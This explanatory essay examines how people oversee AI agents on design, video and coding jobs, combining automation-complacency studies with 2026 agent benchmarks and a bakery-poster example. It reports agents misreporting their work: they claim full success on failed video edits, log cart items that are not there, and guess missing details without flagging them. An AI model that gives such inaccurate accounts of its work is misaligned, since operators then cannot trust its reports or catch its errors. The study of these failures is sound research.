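Suppose the brief has a fault one time in ten, the operator would notice it in a sample four times in five, and checking the sample takes her three minutes. The check is worthwhile if she would lose more than 37.5 minutes to a spoiled batch. If she intends to check the files straight away and nothing has left the folder, she would lose little more than the ten minutes a rerun takes. The sample then prevents less than a minute of lost time on average, so she may as well let the agent finish. If the agent sends the files directly to the printer, she might lose an eight-hour working day, plus the printer's bill, and the sample prevents 38 minutes of lost time on average. For a new client, the chance of a fault might be nearer one in two, which lowers the threshold to 7.5 minutes, less than the rerun takes.

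The agent has to make the sample the same way it will make the rest of the batch. If it makes the first poster with six separate calls and then writes a script for the other forty-nine, the designer has approved a method that the agent no longer uses. She should ask for the script first, have the agent run it on one or two rows of data, and open the exported PDF instead of a preview, because bleed and colour can go wrong at export.

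### Wrong goal, missing constraint, wrong source file

Her chance of noticing a fault in the sample depends on which part of the brief is wrong.

Suppose the client wanted window posters that people could read from across the street, but the designer's brief described posters to hang beside the till. The agent can follow that brief well and still produce nothing usable. The designer may approve the sample because it matches her brief. The client would probably see the problem at once, which is a good reason to send the client one poster before making fifty. Fixing it means redesigning the poster.

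A missing constraint is a rule that the brief leaves out. For example, the bakeries may forbid computer-generated scenery around their bread, but nobody told the agent, so it generates extra background to fill the landscape format. An upright sample won't show the problem, and even a landscape one will look fine to a designer who doesn't know the rule. Once she learns of it, she can usually keep the layout and redo one step.

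A wrong source file, such as August's spreadsheet in place of September's, is often the easiest mistake to repair, because the agent only has to run the job again with the right file. It can also be the hardest to notice, because the sample looks right, follows the brief and shows plausible prices. The operator will catch it only by checking the spreadsheet's date or comparing the sample with something else the client sent.

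### Agents with incomplete instructions

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when part of a brief is missing. They removed one or two details from each of 285 tasks, which came from tests of tool use, office work and programming, not design. They classified each detail as a goal, constraint, input (such as which file to use) or context (such as who "the team" is). In half of the experiment, agents could question a simulated user who had the missing information. The score was the share of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts, which overstates the agent's usefulness to an operator, who normally wants the first attempt to be right.

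Claude Opus 4.5 completed all 100 tool-use tasks when it had full instructions. With incomplete instructions it completed 47%, or 78% if it could ask questions. It completed 37% of tasks with a missing constraint, 41% with a missing input and 42% with a missing goal, but 92% with missing context, apparently by working out the answer from what it could see. Completion fell more than it would with an ordinary careless brief, because the researchers chose half of these tasks from those that agents always failed without the missing detail.

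Vague details sometimes did more harm than missing ones. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file" or "an appropriate color", agents often made confident wrong assumptions, but they could sometimes recognise the gap if the detail was deleted. "Use the latest price list" may therefore be worse than no instruction if the project folder contains three price lists.

Agents differ in how readily they ask questions. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. The operator's instructions also affect how often an agent asks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the instructions described the user as sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, but 124 when they described a busy executive who should not be disturbed. Being able to ask raised its average progress by 25.6 points with the waiting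 user and by 16.7 with the executive. A designer who writes that she is in meetings all day should expect the agent to guess more often.

Late answers help less than early ones, and how much less depends on what is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 tasks of the same kind and supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions.

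| When the missing detail arrived (tool-use tasks) | Success, goal missing | Success, input missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

These runs lasted between 6 and 20 actions, so "after 10%" means after the first action or two. A correction to the goal had lost about three quarters of its value by 30% of the run and all of it by 70%. Agents told near the end which data to use did worse than agents never told. Constraints lost value more slowly in programming tasks, where scores fell from 0.81 to 0.68 as the information came later, compared with 0.56 for agents that never received it. Some of these groups were small, between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model, so the order of the effects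 is more reliable than the exact figures.

When the models decided for themselves when to ask questions, they asked too late or not at all. In 300 further sessions on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may have better habits, but a later generation showed the same weakness on the longer jobs in *OSWorld 2.0*. Some agents submitted an application for a US exchange-visitor certificate with financial evidence missing, although they had a tool for requesting it from the user.

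The bakery designer is in a better position than these tests suggest, because she can throw away a bad run and start again. She can also tell the agent to list its questions and assumptions before it makes anything, when her answers are most useful. Experiments discussed later test whether operators notice a wrong assumption when an agent shows it to them.

### Success rates in creative programs

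A clear brief does not guarantee a good file. Researchers have tested agents on realistic creative jobs in 2026, and their results differ greatly depending on whether they count finished jobs or give partial credit.

The 108 jobs in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and involve ordinary desktop programs, including the image editor GIMP, the video editor Shotcut and the sound editor REAPER. Each job has about 27 checkpoints. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned more than half of the available credit but fully completed only about a fifth of the jobs. None of the agents whose results XLANG Lab plotted completed any job that takes a person more than 163 minutes. The tests date from June, and companies have since released stronger models.

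In *BlenderWorld*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen agents 223 briefs for 3D work in Blender, some with photographs or videos to follow. They converted each brief into about twelve yes-or-no requirements and had an AI model judge the results from rendered pictures and the file's structure. GPT-6 Astra averaged 79.9 out of 100 but met every requirement on only 42.2% of jobs. Some agents built objects that looked right from one camera position but wrong from another. An operator who checks only the one picture the agent rendered would miss that.

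*Timeline-Bench* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) tests AI agents on 56 real video editing assignments, each with raw footage and a brief. An edit succeeded if it met the technical and written requirements and three AI judges scored it sufficiently above a professional's version. The researchers set that margin using the blind judgments of 43 video editors. The average agent succeeded on 14.0% of assignments. Of the 771 failures, 562 met every stated requirement and fell short only on quality. The human editors preferred the professional version in 83.5% of their judgments, mainly for its polish, choice of shots and pacing.

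The agents claimed full success in their final messages in 93% of runs, and in 95.5% of the runs whose edit failed a test. Most had checked their work, but mainly for technical defects. Only 5.5% of the problems they reported after a check concerned pacing, story or choice of shots, compared with 66% of the editors' notes. An operator therefore learns almost nothing about the quality of the video from reading "all requirements met" at the end of a trace.

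*GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated knowing how to use a program from knowing how much to change. Each of its 500 tasks had a starting picture and a target picture, which the team had made with known settings in one of five programs: GIMP, Inkscape, Blender, and the photo editors darktable and RawTherapee. The agent received either the tools and exact values, the tools and the target picture, or only the target picture. A program compared the colours of the agent's result with those of the target. To pass, an edit had to cover at least three quarters of the difference between the starting and target pictures and end close to the target.

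| Test | Best agent | Passed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0*, long desktop jobs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% of the credit |
| Fang and colleagues, Blender briefs | GPT-6 Astra | 42.2% | 79.9 out of 100, half of it for visual quality |
| Gupta and colleagues, video edits | GPT-6 Astra with general editing advice | 26.8% | None; 93% passed every test except quality |
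| Yang and colleagues, exact values given | Several by script, Claude Opus 5.5 through the interface | 100% by script, 98.8% through the interface | 1.00 and 0.98 of the way to the target |
| Yang and colleagues, tools and target picture given | GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.0% by script, 32.7% through the interface | 0.50 and 0.55 |
| Yang and colleagues, target picture only | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.4% by script, 17.8% through the interface | 0.38 and 0.41 |

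The pass rates are not comparable across tests because each test has its own standard. The colour test is strict, and human judges accepted even the exact target edit only 80% of the time. A real client might also be happy with several different looks. But the human judges agreed with the automatic verdict on the agents' own results 90% of the time.

The column of full passes matters more to the bakery designer, because a client would reject a poster with the wrong price even if the town, date, picture and typeface were right. That poster would still earn most of the partial credit.

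### Can a stronger model fill in the gaps?

As models improve, they may need less careful briefs when they can find the missing details themselves, as a good human assistant would. In the tests, Claude Opus 4.5 managed without most of the missing context. In programming tasks from the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever asked questions, and it completed 79% with details missing, against 96% with full instructions. The existing code presumably contained many of the answers. A design project contains some too. An agent can read the page size and typefaces from the master InDesign file, so the designer needn't repeat them.

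Judging how far to take an edit has proved harder. In the colour test, a model about 500 times larger than the smallest in its family raised its pass rate only from 1.4% to 10.5% when it had the tools and the target picture. Giving the models the programs' manuals didn't help, but giving them measurements of how the starting picture differed from the target raised GPT-6.1 Sol from 17% to 47% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 13% to 34%. An instruction such as "raise the exposure by half a stop" therefore gives an agent much more usable information than "make it brighter".

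Yang and colleagues let each agent render its work up to four times and compare it with the target, but the stronger models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always stopped after the first attempt. When the team made them use all four, GPT-6.1 Sol's pass rate rose from 19% to 50% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 13% to 30%. The operator can ask for such comparisons in the brief if she has a target. One finished poster that the designer has approved can serve as the target for the other forty-nine.

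Most real requests include no target. Yang and colleagues sampled requests from two online communities where people ask others to edit their pictures. At least 99% of the requests named no tool, and people typically described a look, such as a warmer or cosier picture. Two bakeries could send the designer identical briefs when one wants a golden loaf and the other wants plain daylight, and no model can satisfy both from the words alone. If seven clients in ten prefer golden, the best guess is wrong for the other three, and each of them gets fifty wrong posters.

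Records of earlier work can supply some of what a brief leaves out. The Decoder reports that Adobe's Firefly assistant learns its user's workflow preferences, and a model with access to last month's approved posters could identify the look this bakery chose. Past choices stop being a reliable guide when the client changes its mind. A stronger model may be better at recognising that the brief leaves a choice open and asking before it makes the first poster, but someone at the bakery still has to answer.

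## Laboratory experiments on complacency before AI agents

When an agent fills a gap in the brief with a wrong guess, the operator can still save the job by noticing. In the 1990s psychologists began to measure how well people notice the mistakes of a machine that usually works. Their participants typically sat at simple flight simulators. Like the bakery designer, they did part of the job by hand while the machine did the rest.

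### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people track a target by hand and manage the fuel in a flight simulation on a PC. An automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems but detected only some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the rest. The share that the routine detected stayed the same for some participants, either high or low, through four 30-minute sessions, while for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

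After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation performed at a constant level were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation kept changing. Some people in the constant group had consistently poor automation, so a good record can't fully explain the difference. Consistent behavior over a long time also seems to matter, whatever the automation's quality.

When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the tracking and fuel tasks so that people only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. Participants did badly when they were busy with other tasks, whereas Bainbridge had worried about bored operators watching quiet displays. On this evidence, the designer is at less risk of missing the agent's mistakes when she only watches it make posters than when she is also cutting a video by hand in another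 window.

### Taking over after a failure

Once someone notices the failure, someone has to do the work. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, used a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists, helped to choose the route. When the system failed, people took longer to decide for themselves, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. In terms of Endsley's three levels, they noticed the facts on the display as well as people who worked manually did, but they understood less of what the facts meant.

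Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss of situation awareness was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who watches the computer pick a route sees only the result and doesn't have to compare the alternatives. The loss was smaller when people kept more control over the decision.

A follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), varied which parts of a control task the computer took over, from watching the displays to generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. While the computer worked, people gained most from having it carry out the actions. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. An agent in InDesign also takes over carrying out the actions. The designer chose the format and typeface, but if the agent fails, she has to repair frames she has never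 worked on.

A delay usually does less harm in design than in flying, but a designer still has to work out how the agent built the page before she can safely change it.

### Missed events and wrong advice

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick counted both forms of automation bias: errors of omission, when people miss an event that the aid didn't announce, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the experiment in detail.

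Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Throughout each flight, they used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. They had ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it returned to normal. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give bad advice, and told them that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six more.

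Students without the aid missed 3% of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 41%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Only one of these students followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

| Events (average per student) | With the aid | Without the aid |
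|---|---|---|
| 88 events at which the aid was right: correct responses | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid didn't announce: noticed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 wrong instructions: not followed | 2.1 | 6.0 (there was no instruction to follow) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In the last row, the students with the aid did better overall, since they gained about 11 events when the aid was right and lost about 6 when it was wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless argued that the gap between aided and unaided students should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The students without the aid come out ahead if an error caused by the aid does more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one. On the poster job, a wrong price that reaches the printer probably does far more harm than a missing font that someone spots in the folder, so a designer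 could find most faults faster with an agent's help and still be worse off.

The students guessed afterwards that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so their mistakes weren't simply a result of overrating it. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more mistakes, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. With 39 people answering a questionnaire after the flights, it isn't possible to tell whether handing over responsibility caused the mistakes.

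Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, in an experiment where 144 students flew alone or in pairs. The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than people flying alone. Adding "Verify" to every on-screen instruction made no difference either. A design studio therefore can't assume that having a second busy person check an agent's files will halve the errors.

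### One explanation for both

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed two separate bodies of research together, one on complacency, in which people stop monitoring, and one on automation bias, in which people follow bad advice. They concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, which agrees with the 1993 result. Complacency affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and it affects teams as well as individuals.

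Their explanation is that when several tasks compete for attention, people take it away from the one that seems to manage without them. If nothing bad happens, they have no reason to restore it and may look even less. In the poster job, the designer opens fifty files in April and ten in June. Noticing a failure makes people look more often, at least for a time.

A decision aid directs attention more immediately because its recommendation arrives before the person has examined anything. She may then act without looking at the evidence, or look at it and not notice that it contradicts the recommendation. That second failure may explain why the designer accepted a substitute typeface with the brand sheet open. The same shortage of attention can therefore cause both this mistake and the failure to open the file.

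This account explains why competing tasks matter so much, and why a warning about the aid's mistakes did little to protect Skitka's students. It is hard to test because when someone misses a failure, researchers know that she didn't respond, but not whether she failed to look, looked without understanding, or understood and trusted the machine more. To separate these possibilities, they have to record where people look.

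### How often one ought to look

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. Someone with several displays to watch has to divide her time between them, so she should look most often where things change quickly, where trouble is likely, or where missing it would be serious. A display that almost never shows anything wrong deserves few looks. Even someone who divides her time perfectly will therefore miss some of its rare failures, especially if they disappear after a few seconds, as the gauge readings did in Skitka's simulator.

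A low detection rate therefore can't establish complacency by itself. The researcher has to work out how often the participant should have looked and measure how often she did. The participant was complacent only if she looked less often than she should have. Looking more often than necessary is the opposite mistake, because she neglects her other work. By this argument, the early experiments measured the consequences of looking rarely and assumed that looking rarely was a fault. In a later simulator experiment with 120 people who were not pilots, Singh, Tiwari and Singh defined complacency as an "inability to detect an automation malfunction". That definition also counts a participant as complacent if she looks as often as she should and still misses a failure.

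As an example of such a standard, suppose an agent makes posters all day while the designer edits a video. Each check on the agent's work takes her two minutes, mostly to find her place in the edit again. The agent goes wrong about once in 400 minutes and keeps going wrong until she looks, and each minute of bad work takes her a minute to fix. If she checks every T minutes, a fault lasts T/2 minutes on average before she sees it.

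| She looks every | Minutes per hour spent looking | Minutes per hour spent on repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12 | 0.75 | 12.75 |
| 20 minutes | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 40 minutes | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 80 minutes | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 160 minutes | 0.75 | 12 | 12.75 |

The designer loses the least time by looking every 40 minutes, which is the square root of 2 × 2 × 400 (twice the minutes a look takes, times the average minutes between faults). Suppose a researcher plants faults at random moments and records a miss whenever the designer hasn't seen one within ten minutes. The designer will miss three in four, even though she is looking at the best interval. If the agent became four times as reliable, she should look every 80 minutes and would miss even more. If a minute of bad work took four minutes to repair, perhaps because the files go straight to a client, she should look every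 20 minutes.

The objection is right about what a missed failure can prove, but some evidence suggests that the participants weren't dividing their time well. In the 1993 experiment, the changing automation was, on average, better than the constantly poor kind and worse than the constantly good kind. If people had matched how often they looked to the average risk, those with changing automation should have caught more failures than one of the other groups and fewer than the other. Instead, they caught substantially more than the people with constant automation. A defender of Moray and Inagaki can answer that unpredictable automation is itself a good reason to look more often.

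The behavior of Skitka's students is harder to defend. They thought the aid missed about one event in five, which was more than it really did, so they should have checked the gauges more often than its real record required. Checking less didn't improve their tracking either, which was no better than that of the students without an aid. However, nobody had told them how much a missed gauge event mattered compared with a tracking error, and their total score was higher than that of the unaided students.

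Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came closer to meeting the standard set out in the objection. They determined which readings a person needed to open to verify an automatic diagnosis completely, and found that participants, on average, opened too few. This establishes how much checking complete verification takes, but whether it was worth the time depends on costs, as in the table.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to include those costs in their 2004 paper, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, which assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was, so better automation did not justify looking less. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, participants with constant, highly reliable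 automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but they improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that complacency should have made them worse, so the poor monitoring must have had another cause. The participants may have needed time to learn a good routine.

A fault the operator misses while checking at sensible intervals does as much harm as one she misses through neglect, but the remedy differs. If she is checking too rarely, she should check more often. If she is already near the best interval, checking more often only takes time from the video, and she would gain more by making each check quicker. In the example, a contact sheet that let her check the latest posters in half a minute would shorten the best interval to 20 minutes and cut the total time lost from six minutes an hour to three.

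### What later research repeated and disputed

Researchers have found the same basic effects in professionals as well as students. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong suggestions from a decision aid while they read mammograms. Accuracy fell at every level of experience, though less experienced readers were more likely to follow the suggestions. Mosier and colleagues, by contrast, found that more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

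The claim that training can't prevent automation bias is less secure. The 2010 review states it without qualification, but the crew experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a partial exception. Students who had heard about both kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling people that they must verify every instruction didn't reliably help. None of the training reduced omissions, perhaps because people had no on-screen instruction to check when an event went unannounced. Later trials tested a separate method, training that exposes people to real failures.

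Alberdi and colleagues (2009) studied errors of omission with alerting systems, partly through a case from health care. They argue that terms like "over-reliance" are misleading because they attribute these errors to one cause when several mechanisms produce them. Organisations then respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of those mechanisms.

Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, offer a rival to the idea that busy people run out of attention. They list effort, situation awareness, trust, vigilance and workload among the explanations researchers have offered, and describe the theory as muddied. They propose that attention shrinks when a task demands too little, so an underemployed person has less of it available when something goes wrong. If they are right, freeing the designer from her other jobs would not keep her alert for long. The 1993 participants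 who only had to monitor did very well, but their sessions lasted half an hour, and an agent may run all afternoon.

### From gauges to creative jobs

Two of the conditions in these experiments recur when someone runs several creative jobs at once. The first is competition for attention. Suppose the designer has one agent working on the posters and another renaming the layers in a set of illustrations, while she edits a bakery's video by hand. The editing stops whenever she looks away, much as the joystick needed constant attention in the simulator, but the agents continue without her, so she will naturally look at the video.

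Long runs of success also occur with creative agents, but their reliability may not be constant. An agent is probably better at some kinds of work than others, so a designer who gives it varied jobs may see something like the changing reliability that kept people alert in the 1993 experiment. The monthly poster job, with the same template and the same fifty shops, is closer to constant reliability, and it is also the job she is most likely to leave to an always-on agent.

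Skitka's students faced an event every 40 seconds on average, and the aid failed about every five and a half minutes, whereas an agent may work for days between serious mistakes. This gives the operator even less practice at finding them. However, a bad PDF stays in its folder until somebody opens it, unless the agent has already sent it out, and a fault shared across files gives the operator fifty chances to see it.

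The students in the simulator also knew what a problem looked like, because a gauge was either in the red zone or not. Eye-tracking work with dials has found that people check a pointer more often when its position and speed suggest that it may cross the limit. A wrong price on a poster gives no such warning. The students could also settle any doubt by looking at the gauge, which the researchers had promised was correct. The designer has that kind of reference only for some things, such as prices and bleed.

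Much of the rest has no single right answer. Two competent art directors can disagree about whether a crop is too tight, so a researcher couldn't score the designer's approval of it as an error of commission, as Skitka did with a wrong button press. An agent may also give reasons for the crop, whereas the aid in the simulator only displayed an instruction. Reading those reasons takes time the designer could have spent on the picture, and they may sound convincing even if the crop is bad.

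## Experiments in which people check an agent's work

Skitka's students had a gauge on the same screen that contradicted each wrong instruction. Someone who supervises an agent receives finished work, often with an account of the steps behind it, and has to decide what to compare it with. Researchers have recently begun to measure how well people do this, mostly using small programs and web searches, where they can be certain which results are wrong.

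### Silent defects in finished code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to build six small Python functions with a coding agent. The functions handled gym records such as class bookings and members' bills. The researchers controlled what the agent delivered so that each round of three tasks contained one correct function, one with a blatant defect and one with a silent defect. Hidden automatic checks rejected the blatant defect, with a comment explaining the problem, but passed the silent one.

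Participants could hand over a function only after it passed the checks. According to their instructions, the checks covered only basic functionality, so a pass didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had an outcome, or 39%. Success depended heavily on the defect.

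| What the function did | Silent defect | Fixed by | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalled each member's bill | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Merged duplicate class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags again in the last step | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Ordered a waiting list | Kept the request listed first instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
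| Reported the status of each machine | Kept the reading listed first instead of the latest one | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Listed who attended each class | Left out members who had already attended another class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Merged overlapping bookings for a room | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

A participant only had to wonder about refunds to find the billing defect, but finding the booking defect required thinking of two classes in the same room, one starting at the minute the other ended. Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 whether nine people fixed the defect or one did.

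### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how well a person thinks she has checked the work. They measured it by asking how confident she was in the result and how thoroughly she had examined the agent's suggestions. Behavioural oversight is what she visibly did to gather evidence, such as reading the code, reopening the task description or trying her own examples. Effective oversight means she found and fixed the defect. A bakery designer who opens all fifty PDFs and feels sure of them has perceived and behavioural oversight, but not effective oversight if she misses the wrong price.

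In 65 of the experiment's 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks on the agent's work. The researchers categorized what participants did and identified where the 43 unsuccessful attempts stopped.

| What happened | Cases | What it might look like on the poster job |
|---|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 | Preflight reports no problems, and the designer sends the files |
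| She checked in a general way | 23 | She reopens the sample poster, or asks the agent to "check everything" |
| She tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 | She looks up the longest town name when the fault is in the prices |
| She produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it | 5 | She puts the posters beside the client's price list and reads past the difference |
| She recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 | She corrects the Leeds price and leaves the other nineteen wrong |

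Two thirds of the failures (29 of 43) therefore happened before the participant had tested any particular requirement. In the billing task, neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge could expose the defect. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero. In another task, one participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether capital letters mattered, tested this, and found that the code failed.

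Some participants asked the agent to look for mistakes or write the tests. This can work if the person understands what the agent tested and what it left out. But an agent that has misread the refund rule may well repeat the mistake in its tests. The designer has the same problem when she asks the agent that filled in the posters whether the prices are right.

People got better during the session, fixing 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of cases), but in the second they more often understood what the evidence meant. Between rounds, the researchers showed them which of their first three solutions were wrong. One participant said this made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Operators seldom get this kind of feedback on their past approvals, so part of the improvement may not carry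 over to their work.

### Confidence, thoroughness and skill

Of the 43 misses, 34 came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, people who fixed the silent defect gave an average rating of 4.30, and people who missed it gave 4.12. Seeing their mistakes between rounds barely changed this, and misses in the second round still averaged 3.94. A studio that asks its designers how sure they are before a job goes to the printer would therefore learn very little about whether they missed a defect.

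Thoroughness ratings were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. However, they gave these ratings after the tasks, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

Time spent is similarly hard to interpret. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, but the longer time includes the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably predict whether someone would miss a defect.

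Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the exact percentages could easily change in another sample, but the pattern supports the theorists' view that an operator has to know the craft. The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so a small-business owner with no design background might not realise how much she was missing. The results are harder to apply to Adobe's creative director, who may have a trained eye without production skills, because no one in this experiment had an equivalent combination.

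### After a visible failure

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, people monitor a machine more closely for a while after they notice it fail. Dissanayake and colleagues could test this because some participants encountered a silent defect soon after a blatant one. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when the agent delivered a correct function in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. A single success might therefore be enough to undo the effect of a failure.

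The evidence for that is thin. Only six people saw a correct function between the blatant defect and the silent one, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The figures also don't quite fit the explanation. Participants who met the silent defect before any blatant one in the round fixed it 39% of the time. If the effect of a failure merely wore off, the six should have fallen back to about that rate, but they did much worse. They may have been weaker programmers than the rest, or unlucky. A larger experiment would have to vary the number of successes after a failure to help a designer decide how long to keep opening every file.

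### Guesses in a browsing agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that an agent made by itself, whereas in the coding experiment researchers planted the defects. The agent was Magentic-UI, from Microsoft Research, which works in a web browser and shows its plan, each action and a series of screenshots. Each of the three studies had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

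In the first study, people ran three jobs at once. One was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed but still didn't reach the correct answer.

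The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can get a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

On the poster job, the agent might similarly make up an opening date because the spreadsheet cell was empty. That poster would look as finished as the other forty-nine. The trace might mention the guess, but participants in the aquarium study found their agent's trace long, repetitive, and hard to pick up again after doing something else. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

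The trace could also be wrong. In another job, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed two. The designer should treat a log entry such as "price updated" as unconfirmed until she has seen the page.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays of an agent's work. The flowchart showed its steps as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent claimed to have met, followed by the assumptions it had made. Participants could always open the full trace. Each participant judged three answers per display, two of which were wrong.

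| Display | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display had its own set of questions, so some of the difference may come from mistakes that were easier to spot. Eight participants had already taken part in the first study. The answers came from runs with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and current agents probably make different mistakes. The figures are a weak basis for choosing between displays, but the reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers are more useful.

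Participants most often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The steps usually were logical, in that the agent had planned to visit the right kind of page and look for the right kind of fact. Its mistake was within one step, where it had read the wrong line or stopped before the end of a list. A summary of the steps looks much the same with or without such a mistake.

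Suppose that 95% of an agent's correct runs look reasonable to the operator, and so do 85% of its wrong ones. If half of all runs are wrong, a run that looks reasonable still has a 47% chance of being wrong, while one that looks unreasonable has a 75% chance. The designer should therefore take a strange step seriously, as some participants did when they caught an error because the agent had skipped one of the criteria, but she shouldn't be much reassured by a sensible list of steps. "Fill in the price from the row" looks sensible even if someone has sorted the price column separately from the rest of the spreadsheet, which would put the wrong prices in the rows.

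The specification display left out the agent's process, and participants using it said they felt cut off from what the agent had done. They opened the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. This extra effort may be one reason they found more errors. In the fly laboratory, too, the fault was visible only in the steps. An operator needs to see both the agent's steps and the requirements for a correct result, and the evidence suggests that she should begin with the requirements.

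### A faster display and the same misses

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts in a final interface. It kept the full trace and added the requirements and assumptions, each linked to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. This time the agent ran on GPT-5.

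| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
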